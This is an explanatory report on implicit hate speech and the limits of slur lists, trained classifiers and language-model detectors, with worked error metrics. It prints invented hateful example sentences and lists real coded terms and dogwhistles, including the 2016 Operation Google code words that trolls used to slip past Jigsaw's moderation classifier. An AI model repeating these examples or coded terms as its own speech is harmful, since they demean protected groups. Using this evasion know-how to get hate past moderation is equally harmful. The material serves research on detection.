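# Implicit hate speech and why word lists and slur filters miss it

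## What implicit hate speech is and how software looks for hate

Hate speech is abuse that targets people for the group they belong to, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Much of it contains no slur or open insult. A writer can demean a whole people with a code word, a sarcastic compliment or an old stereotype, without using a term that anyone would think to ban. Researchers call this implicit hate speech. It is a particular problem for large platforms, which need software to find hateful posts because no staff could read everything. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected the public tweets from a single day in September 2022, a total of 375 million.

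### Where the line runs

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a paper that introduced a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets its members for belonging to it. Protected groups are those defined by age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or sexual orientation. So "You make me sick", said to a stranger, is abuse but not hate speech. A tirade against artists isn't hate speech either, because profession isn't on the list.

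The law draws the line elsewhere. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred, but only against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It omits sex, disability and sexual orientation, though states may add them in their own laws. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the government may not ban speech because the ideas in it offend. *Matal v. Tam*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's (MTSU) First Amendment encyclopedia, describes the case, in which an Asian-American band wanted to trademark a slur against Asians as its name to make the word less hurtful. (A slur that members of the insulted group use without hostility is a reclaimed slur.) Laws also change. *Canada recognizes noose as hate symbol* (Niari,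 2026) reported in June 2026 that Canada's Parliament had passed Bill C-9, a law on hate crimes and hate propaganda that recognises the noose as a hate symbol.

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bars "direct attacks against people" on the basis of certain characteristics. These include caste and serious disease, which are not on Röttger and colleagues' list, but not pregnancy or familial status, which are. "Direct" here means aimed at people rather than at ideas or institutions, and the rule also covers attacks that are not openly hostile. Meta removes certain stereotypes that need no slur, such as the claim that Jewish people control the media, and sometimes treats a word as a stand-in for a protected group where local usage supports that reading.

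These differences affect software because someone has to choose a definition before anyone can build or test a detector. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) compared 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and found that they vary widely in whom they cover and what they forbid. An insult to gay people, for example, counts as hate speech only if the definition includes sexual orientation. The researchers also found that more than half of the research papers had borrowed a definition, sometimes from a different culture. One team labelled Levantine Arabic tweets using an American definition, although Syrian law, for example, focuses only on race.

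### Hostility that the reader must infer

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as a subclass of hate speech that uses coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or circumlocution, to disparage a protected group or individual, or to convey prejudiced and harmful views about them. The reader has to infer the hostility. Explicit hate speech tends to contain particular keywords, and a dataset definition quoted in *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, describes it as "openly expressed, direct forms of hatred and prejudice". *Latent Hatred* notes that extremist groups have used coded language to mobilise people for violence while keeping plausible deniability.

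Here is one hostile claim, that immigrants steal, in three invented versions:

- "The [slur] at number nine are thieves."
- "Immigrants are thieves."
- "Funny how the sheds started getting emptied the month that family moved in."

A filter catches the sentence with the slur once the slur is on its list. "Immigrants are thieves" is harder to catch because both nouns are ordinary words that appear in news reports every day, but it does name the group and state the insult. The remark about the sheds does neither. To understand it, a reader must know that the family came from abroad, perhaps from an earlier post or from living on the street. The reader must also know the stereotype that immigrants steal, and must recognize "funny how" as sarcasm implying that a coincidence of dates is cause and effect. If the family had come from two streets away, the same sentence would be unkind gossip but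 not hate speech.

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, combined the explicit–implicit distinction with a second one: whether the abuse is directed at a particular person or entity, or generalized to a whole category of people. They wanted to sort out a muddle in which some teams labelled messages as hate speech that other teams labelled as merely offensive. Their scheme has four cells, here with an invented sentence in each:

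| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at a person | "You're as lazy as every other immigrant, Pavel." | "Up before noon, Pavel? Your countrymen would be shocked." |
| Generalized to a group | "Immigrants are lazy." | "This was a hard-working town before they came." |

All four sentences in the table are hate speech, but the typology covers abusive language in general, so an insult to Pavel's haircut would also go in the top row. Waseem and colleagues compare the explicit and implicit columns, roughly, to the linguistic concepts of denotation (what an expression literally means) and connotation (the associations it has in a given society). The jibe about getting up before noon depends heavily on connotation, and between two old friends from the same country it may be plain teasing.

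Researchers still distinguish between explicit and implicit abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) includes this distinction as a "directness" dimension and gives "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as an example of implicit abuse.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list, or lexicon, of slurs and hostile phrases. The program flags any post that contains one. Anyone can check the list to see why a post was flagged, and adding a term takes seconds. Waseem and colleagues thought word lists were well suited to explicit abuse, as long as a match wasn't the only criterion, but that a lexicon for implicit abuse might be impractical. A list misses every hateful post without a listed word and flags harmless posts that contain one.

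A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Its builders give it thousands of posts that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers come close to the labels, so the builders do not write the rules themselves. Newer classifiers start from contextual embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word according to the words around it. Many classifiers return a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to act. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem to a reader, from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, stress that toxicity and hate speech are different. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people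 leave a discussion, which fits a foul-mouthed rant about a referee but may not fit a politely worded stereotype. According to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* site, the last day of service is December 31, 2026.

The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model. A moderator writes the rules in plain language, as a policy prompt, and the model applies them to each post without first training on labelled examples. The rules are easy to change, but the results depend heavily on their wording. Korre and colleagues gave three open models different definitions of hate speech and found that the models' answers changed with the complexity of the definition.

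Researchers have adopted better tools without paying equal attention to implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half (55.4%) used language models or other transformers, the type of neural network on which language models are built. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

### Labelled posts, and how far the labellers agree

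Classifiers need labelled posts to learn from, and all detectors need them for testing. To label their tweets, ElSherief and colleagues gave crowd workers a definition of hate speech with examples, and admitted only those who scored at least 90% on a short qualifying quiz. Three workers then marked each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and the majority decided the label. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. When the researchers asked crowd workers to sort implicit hate into finer types, agreement fell below 30%, so they hired three research assistants for that job instead and trained them on seven pilot batches.

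How a team gathers posts matters as much as how it labels them. The quick method is to search a platform for known abusive words, but *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) points out that such a search cannot produce a representative set of implicit abuse. A classifier that uses the results is trained on many slurs and very few examples of implicit abuse.

Raw percentages of agreement can flatter the annotators, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose they call 95% of posts harmless. Two annotators who never read the posts, and handed out labels at random in that proportion, would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Fleiss' kappa, a score for groups of annotators, corrects for this:

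κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on a post, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the annotators in the example agree 95% of the time, their kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, which is much less impressive than 95%.

Röttger and colleagues had five annotators label each sentence and got a kappa of 0.93, which is conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement. But they had written the sentences themselves to be clear cases, and had left out humour because the campaigners they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. ElSherief and colleagues' trained assistants, who were sorting real tweets into several types of implicit hate, reached 0.61 on one batch of 150 tweets and 0.55 on another halfway through the work. Part of the gap comes from the harder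 task, and part surely comes from the material, since people with different background knowledge will read an insinuation differently. This disagreement limits what a detector's score can mean, because the "right answers" in the test are majority opinions.

Once the posts were labelled, ElSherief and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing the model's settings) and 20% for the final test. The test posts, called held-out data, stay out of training because a program can memorise the answers to posts it has already processed, and a good score on those would not show how well it handles new ones.

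In a held-out test, the test posts come from the same collection as the training posts and share its gaps and quirks. Röttger and colleagues warn that a model can score deceptively well by learning simple rules that happen to work in that collection. They also note that hate speech models tend to react too strongly to group names. Cross-dataset tests, which use posts from a different collection, are harder, and models often do poorly on them.

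### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful, and a detector that flags 60. Of those 60, 30 are hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 |

The 30 harmless posts that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 20 hateful posts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flagged, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60.

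F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector needs both high precision and high recall to score well. A program that flags all 1,000 posts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of the two is 0.53, but F1 is about 0.10.

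Accuracy, the share of all posts that a detector sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. The detector in the table gets 950 posts right, or 95%, the same number as a program that never flags anything.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so every category counts equally. For the harmless posts, precision is 920 out of 940 and recall is 920 out of 950, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Averaging that with the 0.55 for the hateful posts gives a macro F1 of 0.76. The program that never flags anything gets 0.49.

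Even a macro F1 can hide a detector's failure to find implicit hate. Suppose that 30 of the 50 hateful posts were explicit and 20 were implicit, and the detector found all the explicit ones and none of the implicit ones. Its macro F1 would still be 0.76. Something similar happens in practice. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian-language test collection, reports results by category for a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that was further trained on the task. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's F1 was 84 for explicit hate. For implicit hate, it was 4 on sarcasm and figurative language, 5 on other indirect forms, and 2 on allusions to culture and history, which made up almost half of the implicit examples.

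A detector's precision also depends on the share of hateful posts in the test, which is 5% in the worked example. Tonneau and colleagues, who had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets, estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. If the same detector ran on 100,000 tweets at that rate, with the same recall and rate of false alarms, it would catch 174 of the 290 hateful tweets and flag about 3,150 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 50% to about 5%.

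Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also causes the classifier to miss more hateful posts. Tonneau and colleagues tried every threshold on the best of the trained classifiers for each of eight languages and found none that gave both high precision and high recall. They also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, without task-specific training, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. In ElSherief and colleagues' collection, 39.6% of the tweets are hateful, more than a hundred times the share on Twitter, so a classifier's precision would be much lower on a live feed than on that collection.

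## A word list at work: Hatebase and the tweets it collected

Hatebase was an online dictionary of hateful words and phrases. The Sentinel Project, an organisation that works to prevent genocide, launched it on 25 March 2013. The organisation's *Hatebase* page describes it as a repository for researchers trying to detect genocide in its early stages, since hateful talk can build up before mass violence. In the months before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, radio stations repeatedly called the Tutsi minority cockroaches, and a foreign listener might not have realised that the word referred to people.

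Users supplied the terms through a Wikipedia-like interface. They also logged "sightings", which were uses of a term at a known time and place. According to Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013), Hatebase suggested that anyone adding a term ask whether it refers to a specific group, whether someone could use it maliciously, whether independent online sources document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet would mean anything. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because a word can meet the other three and still appear mostly in harmless tweets.

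Hatebase became a company in Toronto. Its *The Platform* page advertises data in more than 95 languages and recommends answering hate speech rather than censoring it. In 2022 the operators retired Hatebase to work on other projects. They deleted the user data, ended support for the interface that let other programs query the list, and left the website up as an archive.

### How the matching works

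Take an invented tweet, "Those BIRDS ruined my garden", and a list that includes "bird", as Hatebase's did. A simple word filter handles the tweet in four steps:

1. It converts the text to lower case, so that "BIRDS" becomes "birds".
2. It splits the text into separate words.
3. It reduces each word to a base form, so that "birds" becomes "bird".
4. It looks up each word, and each short run of words, in the list. "Bird" is there, so the filter flags the tweet.

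Without the third step, the list would need a separate entry for every plural and verb ending. Misspellings need more work. An editor can add a common misspelling as its own term. For example, Hatebase listed a misspelling of "gay" that people used to mock gay men and avoid censorship. The program can also undo common substitutions, such as digits for letters, before it looks up the words.

The Sentinel Project's *Meet HateBrain* (2013) describes the program Hatebase used to decide which matching tweets counted as sightings. The program first threw out tweets in which a phrase such as "define" came before the term, since the writer was probably discussing the word. It then accepted tweets whose term had only one plausible meaning, either everywhere or in the country the tweet came from. For the rest, it looked for supporting signs, such as a nearby insult, "go back" or "you're a", and checked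 how often the term had turned out to be a slur before. It sent any tweets it still could not classify to a human moderator.

The program could only work on the 42% of matches that it could place on a map. It settled 37% of those without human help, or about 15% of all matches. The Sentinel Project's *Pilotfish with Eggplant* (2019) describes a rebuilt version that gave each text a probability instead of a yes or no. The new program also identified the language first, because "broad", an old-fashioned insult for a woman in English, means "nation" in Breton.

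Even a perfect version of this program would not have counted hate speech as this report defines it. If one Irish person fondly called another by an anti-Irish slur, Hatebase recorded a valid sighting, on the reasoning that the joke showed how acceptable the word was in that community. That makes sense for tracking how people use words, but it causes trouble when someone uses the same words to find hateful posts.

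### Five tweets in a hundred

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used the Hatebase list without the sorting program. They searched Twitter for its terms and found tweets by 33,458 users. They downloaded those users' timelines, a total of 85.4 million tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term.

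At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The instructions told them to consider the context, and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. For 24,802 tweets a majority agreed on a label:

| Label | Majority chose it | All chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive only | 76% | 53% |
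| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

A filter that flagged every match would have had a precision of about 0.05 on these tweets, or about 19 false alarms for each hateful tweet it found. If only tweets unanimously judged hateful count, it would have flagged about 77 tweets to find one.

The 5% depends on the labellers and their definition. Davidson and colleagues note that people tend to call racist and homophobic slurs hateful but sexist words merely offensive. Since sex is a protected characteristic, some tweets in the 76% might belong in the top row. An earlier Twitter study with looser criteria found 11.6%, but even at that rate almost nine in ten flagged tweets would be false alarms.

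The sample can't give the list's recall because every tweet in it contained a listed term, so nobody labelled the hateful tweets that contained none. About 1,240 tweets in the sample were hateful. If the same users had posted another 100 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 1,240 with one, the list's recall would be 93%. If they had posted another 12,400, it would be 9%. Davidson and colleagues' data would look the same in both cases.

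Other collections give a rough idea of how much abuse a word list catches. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, took six sets of labelled posts and counted how many of the abusive ones contained a word from a list of abusive terms. The share ranged from 32.7% in a set of Facebook posts to 76.9% in a set of Wikipedia comments. These are recall figures for a different list, and for abuse in general. They may also be too high, because many of the 551 words from which that list grew may not be abusive. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, asked three native speakers to check those words, and a majority judged only 151 of them abusive, rejecting words such as "aloof" and "gossip".

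### What the other tweets were

Most of the false alarms were ordinary swearing, including sexist insults about friends and rivals. Others came from homonyms such as "charlie" and "bird", which Hatebase listed although they are rarely hateful.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder problem because the filter correctly detects a slur, but the speaker may not mean it hatefully. Some African Americans use a variant of the N-word among themselves without hostility, and tweets with that spelling were less likely to be hateful than tweets with the other spelling. A list could include one spelling and leave out the other, but it still wouldn't show who was speaking to whom.

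Some people repeat a word without endorsing it. Many tweets in the sample quoted rap lyrics. One tweet asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of Washington's American football team. The name was a slur against Native Americans, and the writer had to use it to object to it. Even the crowd workers labelled this counter-speech as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and picked out the slur.

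### How classifiers inherit the list

A classifier learns from examples, so it should be able to do better than a list. Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on their labelled tweets. The model gives a weight to each word, short phrase and other feature of a tweet, then adds up the weights to estimate how likely each label is. On hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. These scores may be too high because the researchers tested the final model on the same tweets they trained it on, but its precision is still far above the list's 0.05.

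The model's errors were related to the words in the tweets. The tweets it rated most hateful tended to contain several slurs. One tweet without a slur declared that anyone who wasn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States, and the model labeled it "neither". The model's training tweets had all come from a search for Hatebase terms. Davidson and colleagues recommended that future researchers look for hateful training data that doesn't depend on particular keywords.

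Many other teams had collected their data in a similar way. ElSherief and colleagues compared English hate speech datasets and found that most had started from lists of hateful terms, or from other phrases and group names that select for open abuse. They measured the share of hateful posts in each that contained a swear word:

| Dataset | How the posts were found | Hateful posts with a swear word |
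|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues (2018) | Offensive terms | 73.9% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Hatebase terms | 69.8% |
| de Gibert and colleagues (2018) | The white-supremacist forum Stormfront | 7.8% |
| ElSherief and colleagues (2021) | Hate groups' accounts, minus tweets with listed terms | 3.2% |

On Stormfront, where the collectors didn't search for abusive words, hateful posts contained swearing about a ninth as often as in the Hatebase tweets. A model trained on the Hatebase tweets can therefore classify many of them correctly by learning to recognise swearing, but this would help it much less on a forum where racists write politely.

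Searching by topic instead of by slur also biases a dataset. Wiegand and colleagues examined a popular dataset by Waseem and Hovy (2016), who had searched Twitter for words likely to appear alongside abuse. Many of the resulting tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of those were sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset therefore included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

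Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. The classifier had scored well on the original data, with a macro F1 of 80.5 out of 100, but removing just 25 topic words from the text cut that to 74.7. One account had also written 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, so a model could succeed by recognising one person's style.

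In cross-dataset tests, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five collections. Classifiers trained on either of the two collections with the most explicit abuse scored about 85 on the other, presumably because words that are insults on Wikipedia are usually insults on Twitter too. Datasets with more implicit abuse transferred less well.

Razo and Kübler doubted that the sampling method explained all of this, because the six collections also came from different websites. When they applied both methods to the same two large sets of comments, the differences were mostly smaller. They concluded that the source of the text can matter more than how researchers sample it. Their result weakens the comparison between Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, but not the football test, which used only tweets.

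### Dialect and the names of groups

The people who label posts can add a bias of their own. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how annotators judge tweets in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Models trained on existing labelled collections were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they were in African American English, or if their authors identified themselves as African American, as they were to call other tweets offensive. The models had learned this pattern from the human labels.

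Sap and colleagues then found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. Since the words hadn't changed, this is good evidence that part of the bias comes from misreading. Telling annotators the dialect is also an easy way to reduce this bias in new datasets, but it doesn't correct labels already in use.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, including the Hatebase one, and found that the classifiers flagged African American English at substantially higher rates. The gap remained when the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word, so the classifiers were not simply reacting to slurs that some speakers use more often, and a shorter list of banned terms would not have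 removed the gap.

Names of groups cause a related error. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), from Google's Jigsaw unit, examines it using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labelled for toxicity, along with a test set of made-up sentences. In these sentences a tester can change the group name and keep everything else the same, so the name must have caused any jump in the score.

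Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to imbalances in the training data. Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic, but 60% of those containing the word "gay" are, because people so often use it as an insult. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not, but it will also flag a man's comment that he is gay. Real datasets can be more lopsided. In one that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. Davidson and colleagues' classifier misclassified a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor. One remedy is to add harmless posts containing the word to the training data, so that the model stops treating it as a sign of abuse.

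Later work has linked these faults to how researchers collect data. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, argue that models trained on data from keyword searches become so sensitive to slurs that they often flag victims of abuse who discuss or reclaim the words. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, avoided keyword searches by building a dataset to represent a single day on Twitter.

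Some of the damage may be repairable. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) suspected that existing collections contained implicit hate that annotators had missed. They had influential examples relabelled and used two language models, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4o, to help expand the data. Their F1 on implicit hate rose by 12.9 points over the baseline. This suggests that poor labelling was part of the problem, alongside the choice of search terms.

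### The case for keeping a list

The operators of Hatebase knew the objection that hate speech has more to do with context than vocabulary. They answered that vocabulary was "low-hanging fruit" and that a broader approach could come later. Lists also take very little computing power to run and are easy to inspect and update. Despite their findings, Davidson and colleagues advised anyone who needed a list to choose a short, precise one over a long one, and published a cut-down version of Hatebase's.

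Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combine a word list with a language model. They gathered terms marked as derogatory or offensive in Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, and after filtering had 3,904 English entries, plus smaller lists in French and Greek. Each entry describes the term's harmless meanings as well as its hateful ones. When the program finds a listed term in a post, it passes the post and the description to the model, which decides whether the writer used the term offensively. A separate prompt asks the model to look for attacks on a group without using the list. The system flags a post if the model finds either an offensive use of a listed term or an attack on a group.

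Volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets as a test, three people to a tweet. These are the English results with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, then model | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Model without list | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Both routes | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Adding the list route raised recall by 13 points and lowered precision by one point. The high precision in the top row comes from the list and the model together, and it would be lower on a live feed because roughly half of the test set was hateful. Still, it is far above the 5% that plain matching achieved on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, which suggests that a model can remove many of the false alarms caused by homonyms and quotation.

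With a recall of 0.29, the list would make a poor first pass. If a platform had saved money by sending only matching posts to a model, it would have missed 71% of the hate speech in these tweets, however good the model was, because those posts would never have reached it. Liartis and colleagues avoided this by running both the list and the model on every post, which gives up the saving.

It is also unclear how much a list will add in future. With a smaller, open model in place of Claude, the list raised the French F1 from 0.67 to 0.81 but left the English F1 at 0.82. Some of the tweets that the list helped to catch might not count as hate speech under this report's narrower definition, because Liartis and colleagues include slurs used to tease a friend who isn't in the insulted group. They argue that the list's main value lies in rare and new terms, which general-purpose models may not know.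 That is plausible, but their test set contained few such terms, so the scores can't show whether it is true.

A word list is easier to justify for studying a huge archive, where nobody will lose an account over a wrong match. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, searched 111 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives, for 1,598 terms from a list called the Weaponized Word. They counted the 3.7 million messages that contained a listed term as hate speech.

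To check the list, Markowitz and Taylor had GPT-4o rate the hatefulness of 1,000 messages from 1 to 6, half with a listed term and half without. Messages with a listed term averaged 2.39 and the others 1.48. They concluded that the list worked as intended, and it did pick out nastier messages. But on their scale, 2 means mildly derogatory and 3 means moderately hostile, so many of the 3.7 million flagged messages were probably not hate speech. There were also so many unflagged messages that if only 3% were hateful, the list would have missed 3.2 million, almost as many as it flagged.

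A list also goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. In Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*, Tony McAleer, a former skinhead recruiter, compares the job to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, because hate groups keep changing the words they use. Hatebase relied on volunteers and a small company to keep up with these changes. Its list has been an archive since 2022 and doesn't include newer terms.

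## Coded words: Operation Google and the dogwhistle glossary

A word list can also fail on coded terms that its editors know, if the terms are everyday words. In 2016 some users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, started a code in which harmless words stood for minorities. Most were the names of technology products. "Google" meant Black people, "Skype" Jews, "Yahoo" Mexicans and "Bing" Chinese people. "Skittle", a sweet, meant Muslims. Users then wrote hateful posts with these words in place of slurs or the groups' names.

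Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online* traced the code to a 4chan post about a new program that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, had made to find abusive comments. The users called their campaign Operation Google, and they wanted to evade the program and trick it into blocking the names of Google's services. The second aim could not have worked on Google's search engine, because at the time Jigsaw's program only screened reader comments on the *New York Times* website.

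Operation Google created a problem for word lists. A list that omits "skype" misses the coded posts, but one that includes it also flags ordinary posts about video calls, which is roughly what the trolls wanted. Hatebase had a milder form of this problem with "bird" and "charlie", because far more people write about googling something than about birds.

### Telling the two uses apart

Quartz expected machine learning to handle the code words, because a program could work out from the context whether "google" meant a company or a race. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) tried this in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*. They searched Twitter for the known code words and collected about a quarter of a million English tweets. They labelled tweets by hand until they had similar numbers of each kind, 1,048 hateful and 951 harmless. The harmless tweets included "I skype my mom everyday" and one warning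 a racist that everyone now knew what the words meant, because its writer was defending the groups being targeted.

Their classifier ignored word order. It recorded which common words a tweet contained and learned how to separate the two kinds on that basis. Magu and colleagues tested it by splitting the tweets into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test:

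| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 873 | 175 |
| Harmless tweets | 236 | 715 |

The program identified hateful tweets with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.83. Averaged over both kinds of tweet, the figures were 0.795 and 0.794. This is a good result for such a simple program, and it means that the surrounding words carry a lot of information. The clues most strongly linked to hateful tweets included "#MAGA", "#AltRight", "white", "war" and triple parentheses, which antisemites put around a name to mark the person as Jewish. No single clue was strong. The highest correlation was 0.149, where 1 would be a perfect match.

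The precision would be lower on a live feed, where hateful tweets are rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 tweets with one of these words were hateful, it would be about 15%. To reduce this problem, Magu and colleagues sensibly used the classifier to look for accounts rather than single tweets. They listed an account only after several of its tweets had been flagged, so one wrongly flagged tweet about Skype wouldn't put anyone on the list.

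### How a dogwhistle works

Operation Google was a substitution code aimed mainly at software. Politicians and extremists have long used a subtler code, the dogwhistle, on human audiences. A dogwhistle is an expression that has an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready have developed a theory of how dogwhistles work, which McCready (2020) sets out with real examples in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*.

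In 2014 the US congressman Paul Ryan spoke on the radio of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular, of men not working". On McCready's reading, many listeners, the out-group, heard a remark about city districts, while others heard "African American neighborhoods" and the stereotype that Black men are lazy. Ryan never mentioned race, so he could deny having meant it. But a speaker who uses coded words risks being understood by people outside the intended audience, and Barbara Lee, a fellow representative, called the remark a "thinly veiled racial attack".

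Deniability separates a dogwhistle from a slur. Someone who calls a German by an ethnic slur cannot sensibly claim to have nothing against Germans, because contempt is part of the word's meaning. But someone who mentions that a neighbour is "on welfare" can sensibly deny any hostility to welfare recipients, because a person can know what "welfare" means without ever having come across the racial stereotype attached to it.

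One theory is that hearers infer a dogwhistle's second meaning from their own beliefs. If they think that inner cities are Black neighbourhoods, they will take a remark about inner cities as a remark about Black neighbourhoods. McCready objects that "downtown neighborhoods" should then work as well as "inner city", and it doesn't. The second meaning has become attached to the particular phrase, though not firmly enough to be part of its dictionary meaning. It therefore makes sense to compile a list of such phrases for software to search for, but finding one in a post doesn't settle what the writer meant.

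Henderson and McCready's own answer is that hearers first work out what sort of person is speaking. A listener starts with some belief about how common each type of speaker, or persona, is, and updates it on hearing the message:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

Here P(p) is how likely the listener thought persona p was beforehand, and P(m | p) is how likely such a person would be to use message m. One of McCready's examples is the phrase "big pharma", which is common in anti-vaccine circles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two listeners both think one politician in ten opposes vaccines. The first knows those circles and believes that politicians who oppose vaccines are four times as likely as others to use the phrase. After hearing a politician use it, this listener puts the chance that the speaker opposes vaccines at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. The second listener sees no connection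 between the phrase and vaccines, and stays at 10%.

A dogwhistle benefits the speaker if most of the listeners who recognize it approve of it. Once hostile listeners learn the code, it does the speaker more harm than good. Dogwhistles therefore have something like a "life cycle", the term used in *The utility of (political) dogwhistles*.

McCready distinguishes two types:

- **Identifying dogwhistles** only signal who the speaker is. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness and faith. To many Christians the phrase evokes the power of Jesus, so it marked Bush as an evangelical. It probably added nothing to what he was claiming about Americans.
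- **Enriching dogwhistles** also change the message. "Inner city" on the hostile reading picks out Black neighbourhoods, and the sentence becomes a claim about Black people.

Only some dogwhistles are hate speech. Bush's phrase attacked nobody, but an enriching dogwhistle can turn a bland sentence into an attack on a protected group. An identifying dogwhistle can also matter to a moderator, because knowing that the writer is a white supremacist changes how one reads the rest of the post.

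### A glossary of 340 terms

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, built the first large glossary of dogwhistles. It has 340 English entries and more than 1,000 variant forms, mostly from the United States. They drew on academic work, journalism, blogs and wikis written by volunteers. Each entry gives the covert meaning, a source for it, and at least one real example with its context.

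They labelled every entry in three ways. Register separates 193 formal terms, which a mainstream politician might use, from 147 informal ones that mostly began online. Persona is the identity that the term signals: the largest groups are racist (76 entries), transphobic (73) and antisemitic (73). Type builds on Henderson and McCready's distinction:

| Type | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signals the speaker only | 87 | Milk, as a symbol of white "purity" |
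| Adds meaning: names an idea or policy | 118 | "Law and order" |
| Adds meaning: stands for a group | 135 | "Cosmopolitan", for Jewish |

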